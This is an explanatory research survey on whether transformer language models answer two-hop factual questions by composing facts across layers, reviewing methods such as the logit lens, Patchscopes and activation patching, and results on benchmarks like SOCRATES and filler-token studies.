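# Do Transformers Compose Facts in Sequential Internal Stages? The Evidence and What It Means for Editing

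## Two-hop questions and how researchers look inside a transformer

The answer to a two-hop question depends on two facts, the first of which supplies the subject of the second. For example, a language model might be given the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to complete. The correct completion is Yoko Ono, because John Lennon performed the song "Imagine" and his spouse was Yoko Ono. The prompt names neither person. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses this prompt as its running example to study how large language models handle two-hop questions.

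Language models sometimes complete a prompt such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" at once, without first writing anything about John Lennon. If they do so by combining two facts inside the network, that Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, researchers call this latent composition or latent multi-hop reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model might instead recall the complex fact ("the spouse of the performer of Imagine is Yoko Ono") as one more stored item. Anyone editing the model would then have to correct the complex fact separately, because correcting the simple facts would not change it.

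Researchers write a fact as a triple (e, r, e′), where the relation r leads from the entity e to the entity e′. A two-hop question joins two triples that share an entity:

(e1, r1, e2) = (Imagine, performer, John Lennon)

(e2, r2, e3) = (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

Here e1 is the source entity, e2 the bridge entity and e3 the answer entity. The first hop goes from e1 to e2, and the second from e2 to e3. If we treat each relation as a function, we can write the question as e3 = r2(r1(e1)). Some relations have more than one match, as with Lennon, who married twice. In those cases, Yang and colleagues take r(e) to be the best-known match.

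### The compositionality gap

A model may recall both facts and still fail on the question that joins them. Ofir Press and colleagues documented this shortfall in 2022 in OpenAI's GPT-3 models and called it the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, express it as a share of the questions for which the model gets each hop right separately:

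gap = (questions with both hops right but the two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (questions with both hops right)

The denominator includes only questions for which the model gets both hops right, so a model that never learned whom Lennon married does not add to its gap by failing on the Imagine prompt. If a model gets both hops right for 200 questions and then misses 80 of the combined questions, its gap is 40%.

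Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink as models grew, because accuracy on single facts rose faster than accuracy on two-hop questions. Newer models do somewhat better. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap fell from 72% to 39% in Meta's Llama 3 family between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and from 74% to 49% in the OLMo 2 family between 1 billion and 32 billion. Most of that improvement came at the smaller sizes, and Llama 3 did not improve at all between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, but it writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its figure does not measure latent composition.

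These percentages do not apply directly to the Imagine prompt. They are averages over four tasks, including arithmetic and translating antonyms, and the prompts gave ten input-output pairs without naming the relations. The gap also counts only failures, so a model could have a small gap because it composes facts well or because it has memorised many final answers.

### What one forward pass allows

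A transformer, the type of network behind these models, first cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers in a fixed order. The vector for one token position after a given layer is called its hidden state. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, slightly simplified, the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ is

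h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is the output of the layer's attention sublayer and m the output of its MLP sublayer (a small feed-forward network). Each sublayer adds something to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities determine the next word.

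Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weighted sum over the hidden states there and at earlier positions, so information never moves from a later position to an earlier one. The hidden state at "performer" therefore cannot contain anything about "Imagine", which comes after it. The last token of the song title is the earliest position at which the network could complete the first hop and identify "the performer of Imagine", because the whole phrase is available there. The final answer has to be ready at the last token of the prompt, "is". Biran and colleagues call these two positions t1 and t2.

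The MLP sublayer works on each position separately. Many researchers regard it as a key-value memory, in which a pattern in the hidden state (the key) causes the sublayer to add associated information (the value). Geva and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with simple one-fact prompts. They cancelled either the MLP or the attention updates at the last token of the subject's name over ten consecutive layers, and measured what share of the top-scoring words at that position were related to the subject. Cancelling early MLP updates reduced that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

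The idea that MLPs recall the facts is still only a rule of thumb. In the same study, attention usually delivered the requested attribute to the last position. In 30% of those cases in GPT-2, the weights of a single attention head already linked the subject to the attribute. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that early MLPs are important in GPT models, but found that early attention contributed more in Alibaba's Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

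A forward pass is one run of the prompt through the model's layers. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, and nothing passes back down. A model with 32 layers, like the smaller Llama models that Biran and colleagues examined, can therefore perform at most 32 successive rounds of attention and MLP before it produces a token, however hard the question is. A longer prompt adds positions, but the model processes these in parallel, so the number of successive rounds stays the same.

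For two chained facts, the order of the rounds matters as well as their number. Suppose, using invented layer numbers, that a network stores the fact about Lennon's spouse only in the MLP of layer 10. Layer 10 can use a representation of Lennon that emerges in the hidden state at layer 6, but not one that emerges at layer 15, because layer 10 has already run by then. Latent composition in this order therefore requires either that the bridge entity appear early or that later layers also store the facts for the second hop.

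Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, removes the constraint. Once the model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", those tokens become part of the input, so Lennon's name is available from the first layer. The model can then use all 32 layers to answer the remaining one-hop question.

### Three accounts of a correct answer

A model that answers "Yoko Ono" in one forward pass may do so through staged composition, in which earlier layers find the bridge entity and later layers use it to find the answer. Biran and colleagues report such a pathway.

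The model may also have linked the source directly to the answer. Text about "Imagine" may mention Ono often enough for the model to have learned the association, or the model may treat "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation and map songs to spouses without first retrieving the performer.

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, proposed that a model makes the two hops in sequence but processes several candidate answers in parallel at each hop. Their example is the first letter of the colour of a banana. On their account, the middle layers raise the scores of yellow, brown and green together, and the later layers convert the whole set into scores for y, b and g. They model this conversion as a matrix multiplication, A2 = Q2 · A1, where A1 lists the scores of all possible intermediate answers and A2 lists those of all possible final answers. The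 matrix Q2 depends on the second relation but not on the subject. In the Imagine case, a model might activate Lennon strongly and Paul McCartney weakly, and then Yoko Ono strongly and Linda McCartney weakly.

The accounts make different predictions. The middle column covers a hypothetical experiment that replaces the network's internal representation of Lennon with that of the singer Dolly Parton, whose husband was Carl Dean.

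| Account | Order in the layers | Replacing the bridge entity | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged composition | Lennon appears first, and Ono only after him | The answer becomes Carl Dean | A new spouse for Lennon changes the two-hop answer, provided the edit affects the layers that perform the second hop |
| Direct link | No order required; Lennon may be absent or a by-product | The answer stays Yoko Ono | The two-hop answer stays as it was until someone edits the link itself |
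| Parallel recall | Several performers appear, then several spouses | The answer shifts towards Carl Dean, by an amount that depends on the remaining candidates | The edit changes one candidate's contribution, and the others may outweigh it |

Layer order is the weakest of these tests because parallel recall predicts nearly the same order as staged composition, and a direct link is compatible with almost any order. Replacing the bridge entity separates the accounts better, at least when a model uses only one mechanism. But Yang and colleagues expect a model to combine several pathways on the same prompt, from shallow word co-occurrence to genuine multi-hop reasoning. A replacement that shifts the answer only partway could then mean that staged composition runs alongside a direct link.

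### Four instruments on one prompt

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own output step too early. To look for Lennon at layer 12, a researcher runs the Imagine prompt, takes the hidden state h at "Imagine" after layer 12, and computes

p = softmax(U · h)

where U is the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer to score every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "John" ranks near the top, the researcher counts the bridge entity as present. Repeating this at every layer shows where it rises and falls.

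The logit lens scores single tokens, so a person has to be identified by the first token of their name, and many names begin with "John". It also assumes that middle layers encode information in the same format as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) documents cases where this assumption fails. The logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some model families, including BLOOM and GPT Neo, and even where it seems to work, features may be represented differently from layer to layer.

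The Patchscopes method (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model to describe a hidden state in words. To apply it, Biran and colleagues ran the two-hop prompt and recorded the hidden state at "Imagine" after some layer. They then ran a different prompt, a list of names each followed by a short description (for example, Syria, a country in the Middle East), ending in a placeholder "x". At a chosen layer of this second run, they replaced the hidden state of "x" with the recorded one and let the model continue the text. If the continuation was about John Lennon, they took the recorded state to encode him.

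This recovers entities in early layers, where the logit lens often finds nothing. But the criterion is generous, because Biran and colleagues inserted each recorded state at every layer of the second run, sampled three continuations each time, and counted one success as enough. For a 32-layer model, that is nearly a hundred attempts per hidden state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also caution that the layers after the insertion can add information. The second run contains nothing else from the Imagine prompt, but its layers hold the same stored facts, so a state that encoded only the song might still yield its performer.

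Activation patching replaces a hidden state during a run with one from another run and measures what happens to the answer. In the version that Choe and colleagues describe, a clean run on the intact prompt supplies the hidden states. A corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, here "Imagine", so that the probability of the right answer drops. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run with one hidden state restored to its clean value. The indirect effect of that state is

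IE = P(answer in the corrupted run with the state restored) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

A large value means that the restored state carries much of the information the answer depends on. Averaging these values over many prompts shows which layers and positions matter.

The replacement can also come from a prompt about another song. For example, researchers can take the hidden state at "Jolene" in "The spouse of the performer of Jolene is" and insert it at "Imagine". If the answer changes to Carl Dean, that state determines the answer. This does not show that the model identified Dolly Parton as an intermediate step, because the inserted state contains information about the song as well as its singer, and a direct link from "Jolene" to Carl Dean would produce the same change.

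Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero. To find out when information about the song reaches the end of the prompt, Biran and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to "Imagine" over a window of seven layers and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. Moving the window up through the layers shows which ones the answer depends on. They blocked several layers at once because, with only one blocked, the same information may have crossed in a lower layer. Geva and colleagues found that on one-fact prompts, blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%.

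### Decoding an entity and showing that the model uses it

The logit lens and Patchscopes show that an entity can be recovered from a hidden state, but not that the model uses it there. Khandelwal and Pavlick say of their own logit-lens results that such signals alone do not guarantee causal use. In an example from Shalev and colleagues, yellow and the letter y might both become active because the model associates each of them with bananas. Likewise, "Imagine" could evoke Lennon at layer 10 and Ono at layer 20 with no step leading from one to the other. The sequence would then look staged even though the model linked "Imagine" directly to Ono.

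Biran and colleagues argue that Patchscopes deserves somewhat more weight than a lens or a trained classifier. If the model can extract Lennon from a hidden state in one prompt, there is reason to believe it can do so while answering the two-hop question. This makes it more plausible that the model uses the entity to answer, but doesn't prove it. Failing to decode the entity doesn't prove it is absent either, since the hidden state may encode it in a form the method cannot detect.

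Activation patching and knockout change the computation and measure the effect on the output, so they can show that something matters but not which part of the hidden state is responsible. To show that the model uses the bridge entity, an experiment has to change the bridge entity while disturbing as little else as possible, and the output has to move in the direction expected from the new bridge entity. Yang and colleagues came close to this by nudging the hidden state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" in the direction that most increases the bridge entity's logit-lens score. They then checked whether the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its predictions for "The spouse of John Lennon is".

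## Composing facts or remembering the answer: what accuracy shows

A model's answers are the easiest evidence to collect about latent composition. But even a model that can recall both facts can often reach the right answer to a two-hop question without the bridge entity, so a correct answer doesn't show that it combined them. A test that ignores this will count remembered and guessed answers as composition.

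### Two shortcuts to one answer

Take the prompt "The country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born is". The source entity is Johansson, the bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use a version of this question to illustrate two shortcuts. (The same five researchers wrote the earlier Yang study, which nudged hidden states towards the bridge entity.)

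One shortcut relies on co-occurrence. Johansson is an American actress, so plenty of training text mentions her together with the United States. A model that has learned only this association will complete the prompt correctly without retrieving 1984 or anything about the Olympics. It would give the same answer if the prompt asked about the Winter Olympics, which Yugoslavia hosted that year.

The other shortcut is a guess that ignores Johansson. "United States" often follows a phrase that calls for a country. The United States also hosted two of the four Summer Games between 1984 and 1996. If a test had equal numbers of people born in each of those four Olympic years, a model that always answered "United States" would score 50%.

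Shortcuts of the first kind are common in older test data. Press and colleagues, who named the compositionality gap, built a set of two-hop questions about celebrities. Yang and colleagues found that for 85% of these questions, the source and answer entities appear together in at least one document in Dolma, a public training corpus. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%. A shared document doesn't prove that a model learned the link between the two entities, but it means that a correct answer can't rule out that possibility.

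### Building a test without shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a set of questions, SOCRATES, meant to close both routes. They combined pairs of linked facts from Wikidata, an open database, into about 100,000 test cases. They avoided combinations that tie the source closely to the answer, such as a novel, its main character and that character's creator. They also dropped questions for which a simpler fact about the source gives the same answer. The Johansson question fails this check because the Olympic host was also the country of her birth.

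Some names reveal the bridge entity. For example, a model can guess which country the University of Washington is in without knowing anything about universities. The researchers therefore asked two small models to guess the country from the name alone, and discarded the question if either succeeded. They kept the question about Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, because neither model guessed the country from her name.

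Most developers do not release their models' training data, so to exclude co-occurrence they searched six public training corpora instead, which together hold about 4.8 billion distinct documents. They removed a question if any name for the source and any name for the answer appeared together in even one document. This left about 32,000 questions. They then ran quality checks and reduced the largest group, questions with a year as the bridge entity, which brought the final set to 7,232.

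Guessing depends on the model, so the researchers checked for it during the test. Like Biran and colleagues, they gave each model stripped versions of the prompt, such as one with "the person" in place of the name. If a model answered both the full question and a stripped version correctly, they excluded that question for that model. They also excluded answers that listed several candidates or mentioned the bridge entity first. On the remaining questions, they computed what they call latent composability, which is 100% minus the compositionality gap.

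The guessing filter probably makes the score too low, because it removes only correct answers. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 20 of the combined questions correctly, but would have given ten of those answers without seeing the name. The filter leaves ten correct answers out of 90, so the score falls from 20% to 11%. The model may have really composed the facts for some of the ten removed questions and happened to reach a popular answer.

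### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, including the strongest of 2024. Overall scores were low, at 8.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Average scores were about three times as high on similar questions without the safeguards against shortcuts.

The overall scores conceal a large difference between types of bridge entity:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
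|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

Since 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity, the overall score is nearly the same as the score for years. On a set made up mostly of country questions, the same models would have appeared to compose facts well. But the country questions cover a narrow range, since 101 of the 166 ask for the national anthem of the country where a university is located.

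The high country scores do not seem to come from missed co-occurrences. The researchers removed every country question whose source and answer appeared together in Google's search index, which covers roughly 400 billion documents. In the five models that still had enough questions, latent composability fell by an average of only 3% of its earlier value. The researchers speculate that training text more often combines facts about countries, which might teach models to do the same, but they did not test this.

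Larger models did slightly better. On questions whose component facts both models could recall, GPT-4o scored 6.7 points higher than GPT-4o mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Chain of thought made far more difference, raising GPT-4o's score from 7.6% to 92.8% and mostly closing the gap between countries and years. Telling a model to reason step by step silently did not help, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 6.1% that way, even with a hint to work out the bridge entity. When Claude wrote out its reasoning and still failed, it had named the wrong bridge entity in 96% of cases. So models that could not join two facts silently could nearly always do so once they had written down the right bridge entity.

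### Measurements on newer models

The models in that study are now old, and some later ones do much better on two-hop questions. In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published results on natural facts (real facts that models already know from training). Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of his two-hop questions and 34% of his three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. His questions differ from those in SOCRATES, so comparing his scores with GPT-4o's 7.6% doesn't show how fast models have improved.

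Longer chains remain difficult. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of up to six Wikidata facts and tested open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with their reasoning mode switched off. They used a chain only if the model correctly answered a separate question about each fact in it. The models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, but at most 12% of those with four or more hops.

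Models may have remembered some of the correct two-hop answers instead of composing them. Detkov and colleagues rejected chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain, but they did not search training text for such links. One of their sample questions is about the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. An article about the film could easily mention Steven Spielberg's birth year, even though Wikidata lists it only under Spielberg.

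They also tested the models with the facts stated in the prompt, using invented names for all entities and mixing in 16 decoy chains. Every model now correctly answered 100% of the two-hop questions and at least 94% of the three-hop questions. The Kimi model got 81% right at four hops and 29% at six. So these models can follow several links in one forward pass if the facts are in the prompt, possibly because attention can look up a fact in the prompt at any layer, whereas a fact in the weights is available only at the layers that store it. But the experiment does not test this explanation, and stored facts may instead be harder to retrieve cleanly.

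Some tasks are hard even when the information is in the prompt. In a second benchmark, the same researchers gave models a random network as a list of connections. The models could name a direct neighbour of a given node at least 99% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. That task is harder than following a single chain, because the model also has to rule out nodes directly connected to the starting one.

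All these tests depend on what counts as knowing a fact, and most accept one correct answer. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked for each fact in several phrasings and required consistent answers. In models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, this stricter rule excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed the usual check. Yet the measured rate of composition failure fell by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unreliable knowledge of the facts explained a small part of the failures. The models had to compare or rank dates as well as follow them in sequence, so the share could differ for questions like the Imagine one.

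### Filler tokens and repeated prompts

Giving a model the prompt twice can improve its latent accuracy without changing its weights or having it write out its reasoning. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that repetition improved results in 47 of 70 tests on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models and worsened them in none. The tests used general benchmarks rather than two-hop questions, but the mechanism is relevant to two-hop questions too. In a second copy of the Imagine prompt, "performer" can attend to the song title in the first copy, which it cannot do when the prompt appears only once.

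The other method is to add tokens without relevant content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Greenblatt's 34% for Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions depended on such filler. Without it, the model scored 18%, according to Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*. They measured the effect themselves on two open models:

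| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall an entity, then give a letter of its name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The third task is closest to a two-hop question, such as asking for the last letter of the name of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences worked less well. But the large Qwen 3 model that Brauer and colleagues tried improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense because tokens there cannot attend to the question.

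It may seem that a model uses the extra tokens to think for longer, as it does with chain of thought. But filler, like any lengthening of the prompt, adds parallel computation and no further serial steps. If a model has L layers and the prompt has n tokens, adding k filler tokens changes two quantities as follows:

hidden states computed: n · L → (n + k) · L

longest chain of successive layers before the answer: L → L

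DeepSeek V3 has roughly 60 layers, so 100 filler tokens add about 6,000 hidden states, but every path from the question to the answer still passes through at most that many layers as the model has. Repeating the prompt has the same limit. With chain of thought, a path can pass through up to (t + 1) · L layers after t written tokens, where L is the number of layers in the model.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves related results for idealised transformers. Filler lets a transformer compute some functions it otherwise couldn't. But however many layers a transformer with filler has, adding enough more lets it compute further functions, so filler can't fully replace depth. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) draws the same distinction between filler, which widens the computation, and running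 the hidden states through the layers repeatedly, which deepens it.

The hidden states of DeepSeek V3 are consistent with this account. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens while the model solved chains of equations, where each step needs the previous result. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in earlier layers. With 25 dots as filler, the values spread out over the dots but kept the same order by layer. They caution that this is a visual average over 500 examples of a single task.

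They also showed that the model uses what it computes at the filler positions. Attention reads stored vectors, called keys and values, from earlier positions. For the task of adding a number to a recalled fact, the researchers replaced those vectors at 100 filler dots with vectors from a question about a different fact. On average, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

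Filler such as dots can therefore help with a serial problem as long as the problem's steps fit within the existing layers. If adding dots corrects a two-hop answer, the model already had enough layers for both hops and must have failed for another reason, such as having too few positions at which to retrieve the facts.

### Composition without an order

The best behavioural evidence that models sometimes do compose facts comes from OLMo 7B, a weak open model whose developers released all its training text in training order, along with hundreds of intermediate versions. Yang and colleagues could therefore check directly whether a source and an answer had ever appeared in the same training sequence. They found 110 two-hop questions where the two had never appeared together, and for which the model knew both single facts at some stage of training and was unlikely to be guessing. The model answered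 13 of these questions correctly at some point, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts. The number is small, but neither co-occurrence nor a popular guess explains these answers well.

This shows the order in which OLMo learned the facts, not the order in which it retrieves them in a forward pass. A network that retrieves one performer and then his spouse can give the same answers as one that activates several performers and then several spouses. Even the contrast between countries and years doesn't show which account is right. The model might fail on years because it retrieves them in too late a layer, retrieves them too weakly, or rarely starts the lookup at all.

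The steep fall on longer chains looks more informative. A four-hop question requires three joins between facts. If the best model in *ImplicitHop* made each join at its two-hop success rate of 64%, it would answer about 26% of four-hop questions (0.64³), yet no model answered more than 12%. A network that finds each entity in turn and runs out of suitable layers would produce such a drop. So would a network that represents the first bridge entity weakly and the second more weakly as a result, whether or not the hops have separate stages.

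## Where the bridge and the answer appear in the layers

Researchers have searched each layer's hidden states for the bridge entity and the answer, to find out when the network retrieves each one.

### A separate test for each hop

In the earlier of their two studies, Yang and colleagues built 45,595 two-hop prompts from Wikidata and paired each with a one-hop prompt for its second fact. The prompts cover 52 types of question, such as the birthplace of a novel's author, and no type makes up more than 7.4% of the set. The researchers ran them on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

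One of their examples is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they measured how strongly the model recalls Wonder at the end of the song title. Their recall score is the logarithm of the logit-lens probability for the first token of his name:

R(h) = log softmax(U · norm(h)), read off at the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

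Here h is the hidden state at the end of the title after a given layer, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output step.

Some names are more likely than others in any context, so the researchers compared each prompt's score with that of an altered version. They swapped either the song, putting "Thriller" in place of "Superstition", or the relation, so that the prompt mentioned "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". They counted a success for a layer if Wonder scored higher there with the original prompt than with the altered one. A network that ignored the description would succeed half the time.

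The test of the second hop checks whether the model uses Wonder once it has recalled him. It nudges the hidden state along the gradient of the recall score:

h′ = h + α · ∇R(h)

If p2 and p1 are the model's next-token distributions for the two-hop prompt and for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", their consistency is

C = −½ · H(p2, p1) − ½ · H(p1, p2)

where H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when one distribution predicts the other badly. The researchers counted a success if C rises as α increases from zero. Chance is again 50%, and a randomly initialised model did score at that level. Because C compares the model's answers with each other, the test works even if the model has the wrong name for Wonder's mother.

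The table gives the success rate at the best layer of each model:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song swapped | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation swapped | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop, hidden state nudged | 64% | 65% | 61% |

In the 7B model, both hops succeeded on up to 46% of prompts when the song was swapped and 38% when the relation was swapped. Yang and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 25% and call the evidence moderate. But two independent tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed on about 45% of prompts (0.71 × 0.64). The comparison is rough, since the two rates peak in neighbouring layers, but it suggests that the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. It provides hardly any evidence that the model uses the bridge entity more often on the prompts where it recalls it.

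Some types of question had success rates far above the average. For questions about the national anthem of the country with a given capital, both hops succeeded in 66% to 82% of prompts, depending on the model and the swap. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed a threshold of 64% (80% of 80%) when the source entity, such as a song, was swapped. Several of the strongest types have a country as the bridge entity, which was also the easy case in SOCRATES.

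### Why the first hop had stronger support

The first-hop test is easier to pass. "Superstition" can raise Stevie Wonder's score because the two names often appear together, whatever the prompt asks about the song. Changing the relation while keeping the song in the prompt guards against this. The two smaller models did worse on that version.

The nudge changes one layer at one position, in a direction taken from the logit lens, and the change has to affect the predictions at the end of the prompt. If the network spreads the bridge entity over several layers, or encodes it in a format the logit lens cannot decode, the nudge will miss much of it. Yang and colleagues therefore say their results might be a lower bound on latent composition.

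The first-hop rate rose with model size, but the second-hop rate did not. The researchers suggest this could explain why Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap did not narrow in larger models.

The layers where the tests peak give reason for caution about both hops. The 7B model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. With the song swapped, recall peaks in layer 31, where the score is the log-probability that the model would write "Stevie" straight after the song title. A rise there may mean only that the model expects the singer's name to come next, and there is no later layer to use the name. The nudge succeeds most often at layer 30, which leaves one layer for attention to carry the change to the last token. A whole second hop would hardly fit into that layer. The test also measures only the direction of the effect, so a tiny shift in the predictions counts as much as a large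 one.

These tests therefore do not locate the two hops. They do not check the hidden states for the answer, and they mix prompts the model answers correctly with prompts it gets wrong. Biran and colleagues addressed both problems.

### Six models and 82,020 questions

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions by choosing bridge entities with many Wikidata statements and attaching one fact on each side. They tested Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and EleutherAI's Pythia 6.9B and 12B.

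To filter out questions that a model could answer through shortcuts, they gave each model two shortened versions of each question. For the Imagine question, these are "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model completed either with Yoko Ono, they dropped the question for that model. The first version detects guesses at popular people, and the second detects a strong link between the song and the answer. The filter removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

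This is a weaker safeguard than searching the training text, as was done for SOCRATES. "The spouse of Imagine" is an odd phrase, and a model might complete it with something irrelevant even if it has learned to link the song with Ono. A model that has memorised the answer to the full phrase could also fail on both stripped prompts.

From the remaining questions, the researchers drew a set of correct cases for each model, with at most 100 questions per type of bridge entity. The sets range from 172 questions for Pythia 12B to 656 for Llama 3 70B. To study failures, they drew a second set from questions where a model gets both facts right separately but fails to combine them. For a question to enter the correct set, the model had to answer the two-hop prompt and the first hop alone correctly, but not the second hop alone. The set could therefore include the Imagine question even if the model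 gets John Lennon's spouse wrong when asked directly, although that pattern would suggest a direct link from the song to Ono.

### From the song title to the end of the prompt

Biran and colleagues began at the last token of the source description, which is "Imagine" in the running example. Using Patchscopes, they recovered the bridge entity there in 46% to 75% of correct cases. On average, it first appeared between layers 5 and 9 in the five smaller models, which have 32 to 40 layers, and at layer 27 of 80 in Llama 3 70B.

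The logit lens would have missed most of these early appearances. In Llama 2 13B, the researchers could decode the bridge entity from early-layer hidden states only after further layers had processed them in the Patchscopes run. With hidden states from later layers, decoding worked almost only when they were inserted after the final layer, which is roughly what the logit lens does. This may be why Yang and colleagues, who relied on the logit lens, saw recall peak so late.

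Next, the researchers looked for information moving from "Imagine" to the last token of the prompt, "is". They counted a transfer if they saw any of these signs:

- Blocking attention from "is" to "Imagine" over a window of seven layers made the model lose the right answer.
- An attention or MLP sublayer at "is" added an update whose top-scoring word was the bridge entity.
- Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity at "is".

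At least one sign appeared in 78% to 97% of correct cases, mostly in the middle layers.

Finally, they searched for the answer at "is" and recovered it in 71% to 86% of correct cases. The table gives the share of correct cases in which each item appeared and the average layer of its first appearance, with the Imagine prompt standing in for all questions:

| Model (layers) | Bridge at "Imagine" | Transfer to "is" | Bridge at "is" | Answer at "is" |
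|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 86%, layer 12.8 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 82%, layer 15.5 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 78%, layer 10.2 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 90%, layer 29.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 97%, layer 11.9 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
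| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 94%, layer 11.2 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity appears at "Imagine" first, then the transfer occurs, and then the answer appears at "is". Biran and colleagues conclude that the models resolve the first hop in the lower layers and then use the result to resolve the second hop in the middle and upper layers.

The answer becomes decodable before the network turns it into output. The researchers also looked for the first sublayer at "is" whose own update had the predicted word as its top-scoring token. In Llama 2 7B, this happened around layer 25, about nine layers after Patchscopes first recovered the answer. In all six models, MLP sublayers gave the predicted word the top score more often than attention sublayers did, for example in 69% against 29% of correct cases in Llama 2 13B.

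### What the decoding rates can support

Biran and colleagues did not find the bridge entity at "Imagine" at all in a quarter to a half of the correct cases. Some of these will be failures of the method, Patchscopes, which also missed the answer at the last token in 14% to 29% of correct cases, even though the last token must encode it by the end. If Patchscopes missed bridge entities at the same rate as answers, the true share of correct cases with the bridge entity at "Imagine" would be about 62% in Llama 3 8B (46 ÷ 74) and about 95% in Pythia 12B (73 ÷ 77). This correction is rough because an entity that the model is about to write may be easier to recover than one it uses in passing. Even with the correction, a sizeable minority of answers in the Llama models may not depend on a bridge entity at that position.

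The method can also detect entities too easily. It makes nearly a hundred attempts per hidden state, or about 3,000 per question and position in a 32-layer model. The researchers recorded the earliest layer that succeeded, so a single chance success in an early layer would lower the average. They report no control, such as how often the procedure names Lennon when the song is by someone else. The method also recovered the right answer at the last token in 33% to 65% of the questions that the models got wrong.

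The Patchscopes prompt is another reason for doubt about early layers. It is meant to elicit short descriptions, and a natural description of "Imagine" is "a song by John Lennon". Biran and colleagues counted continuations "of" the bridge entity, but they do not explain whether these included descriptions of something else that mention it.

They argue that their experiments give lower bounds because they look for positive signals. This is true when Patchscopes misses an entity, but not when Patchscopes itself supplies one.

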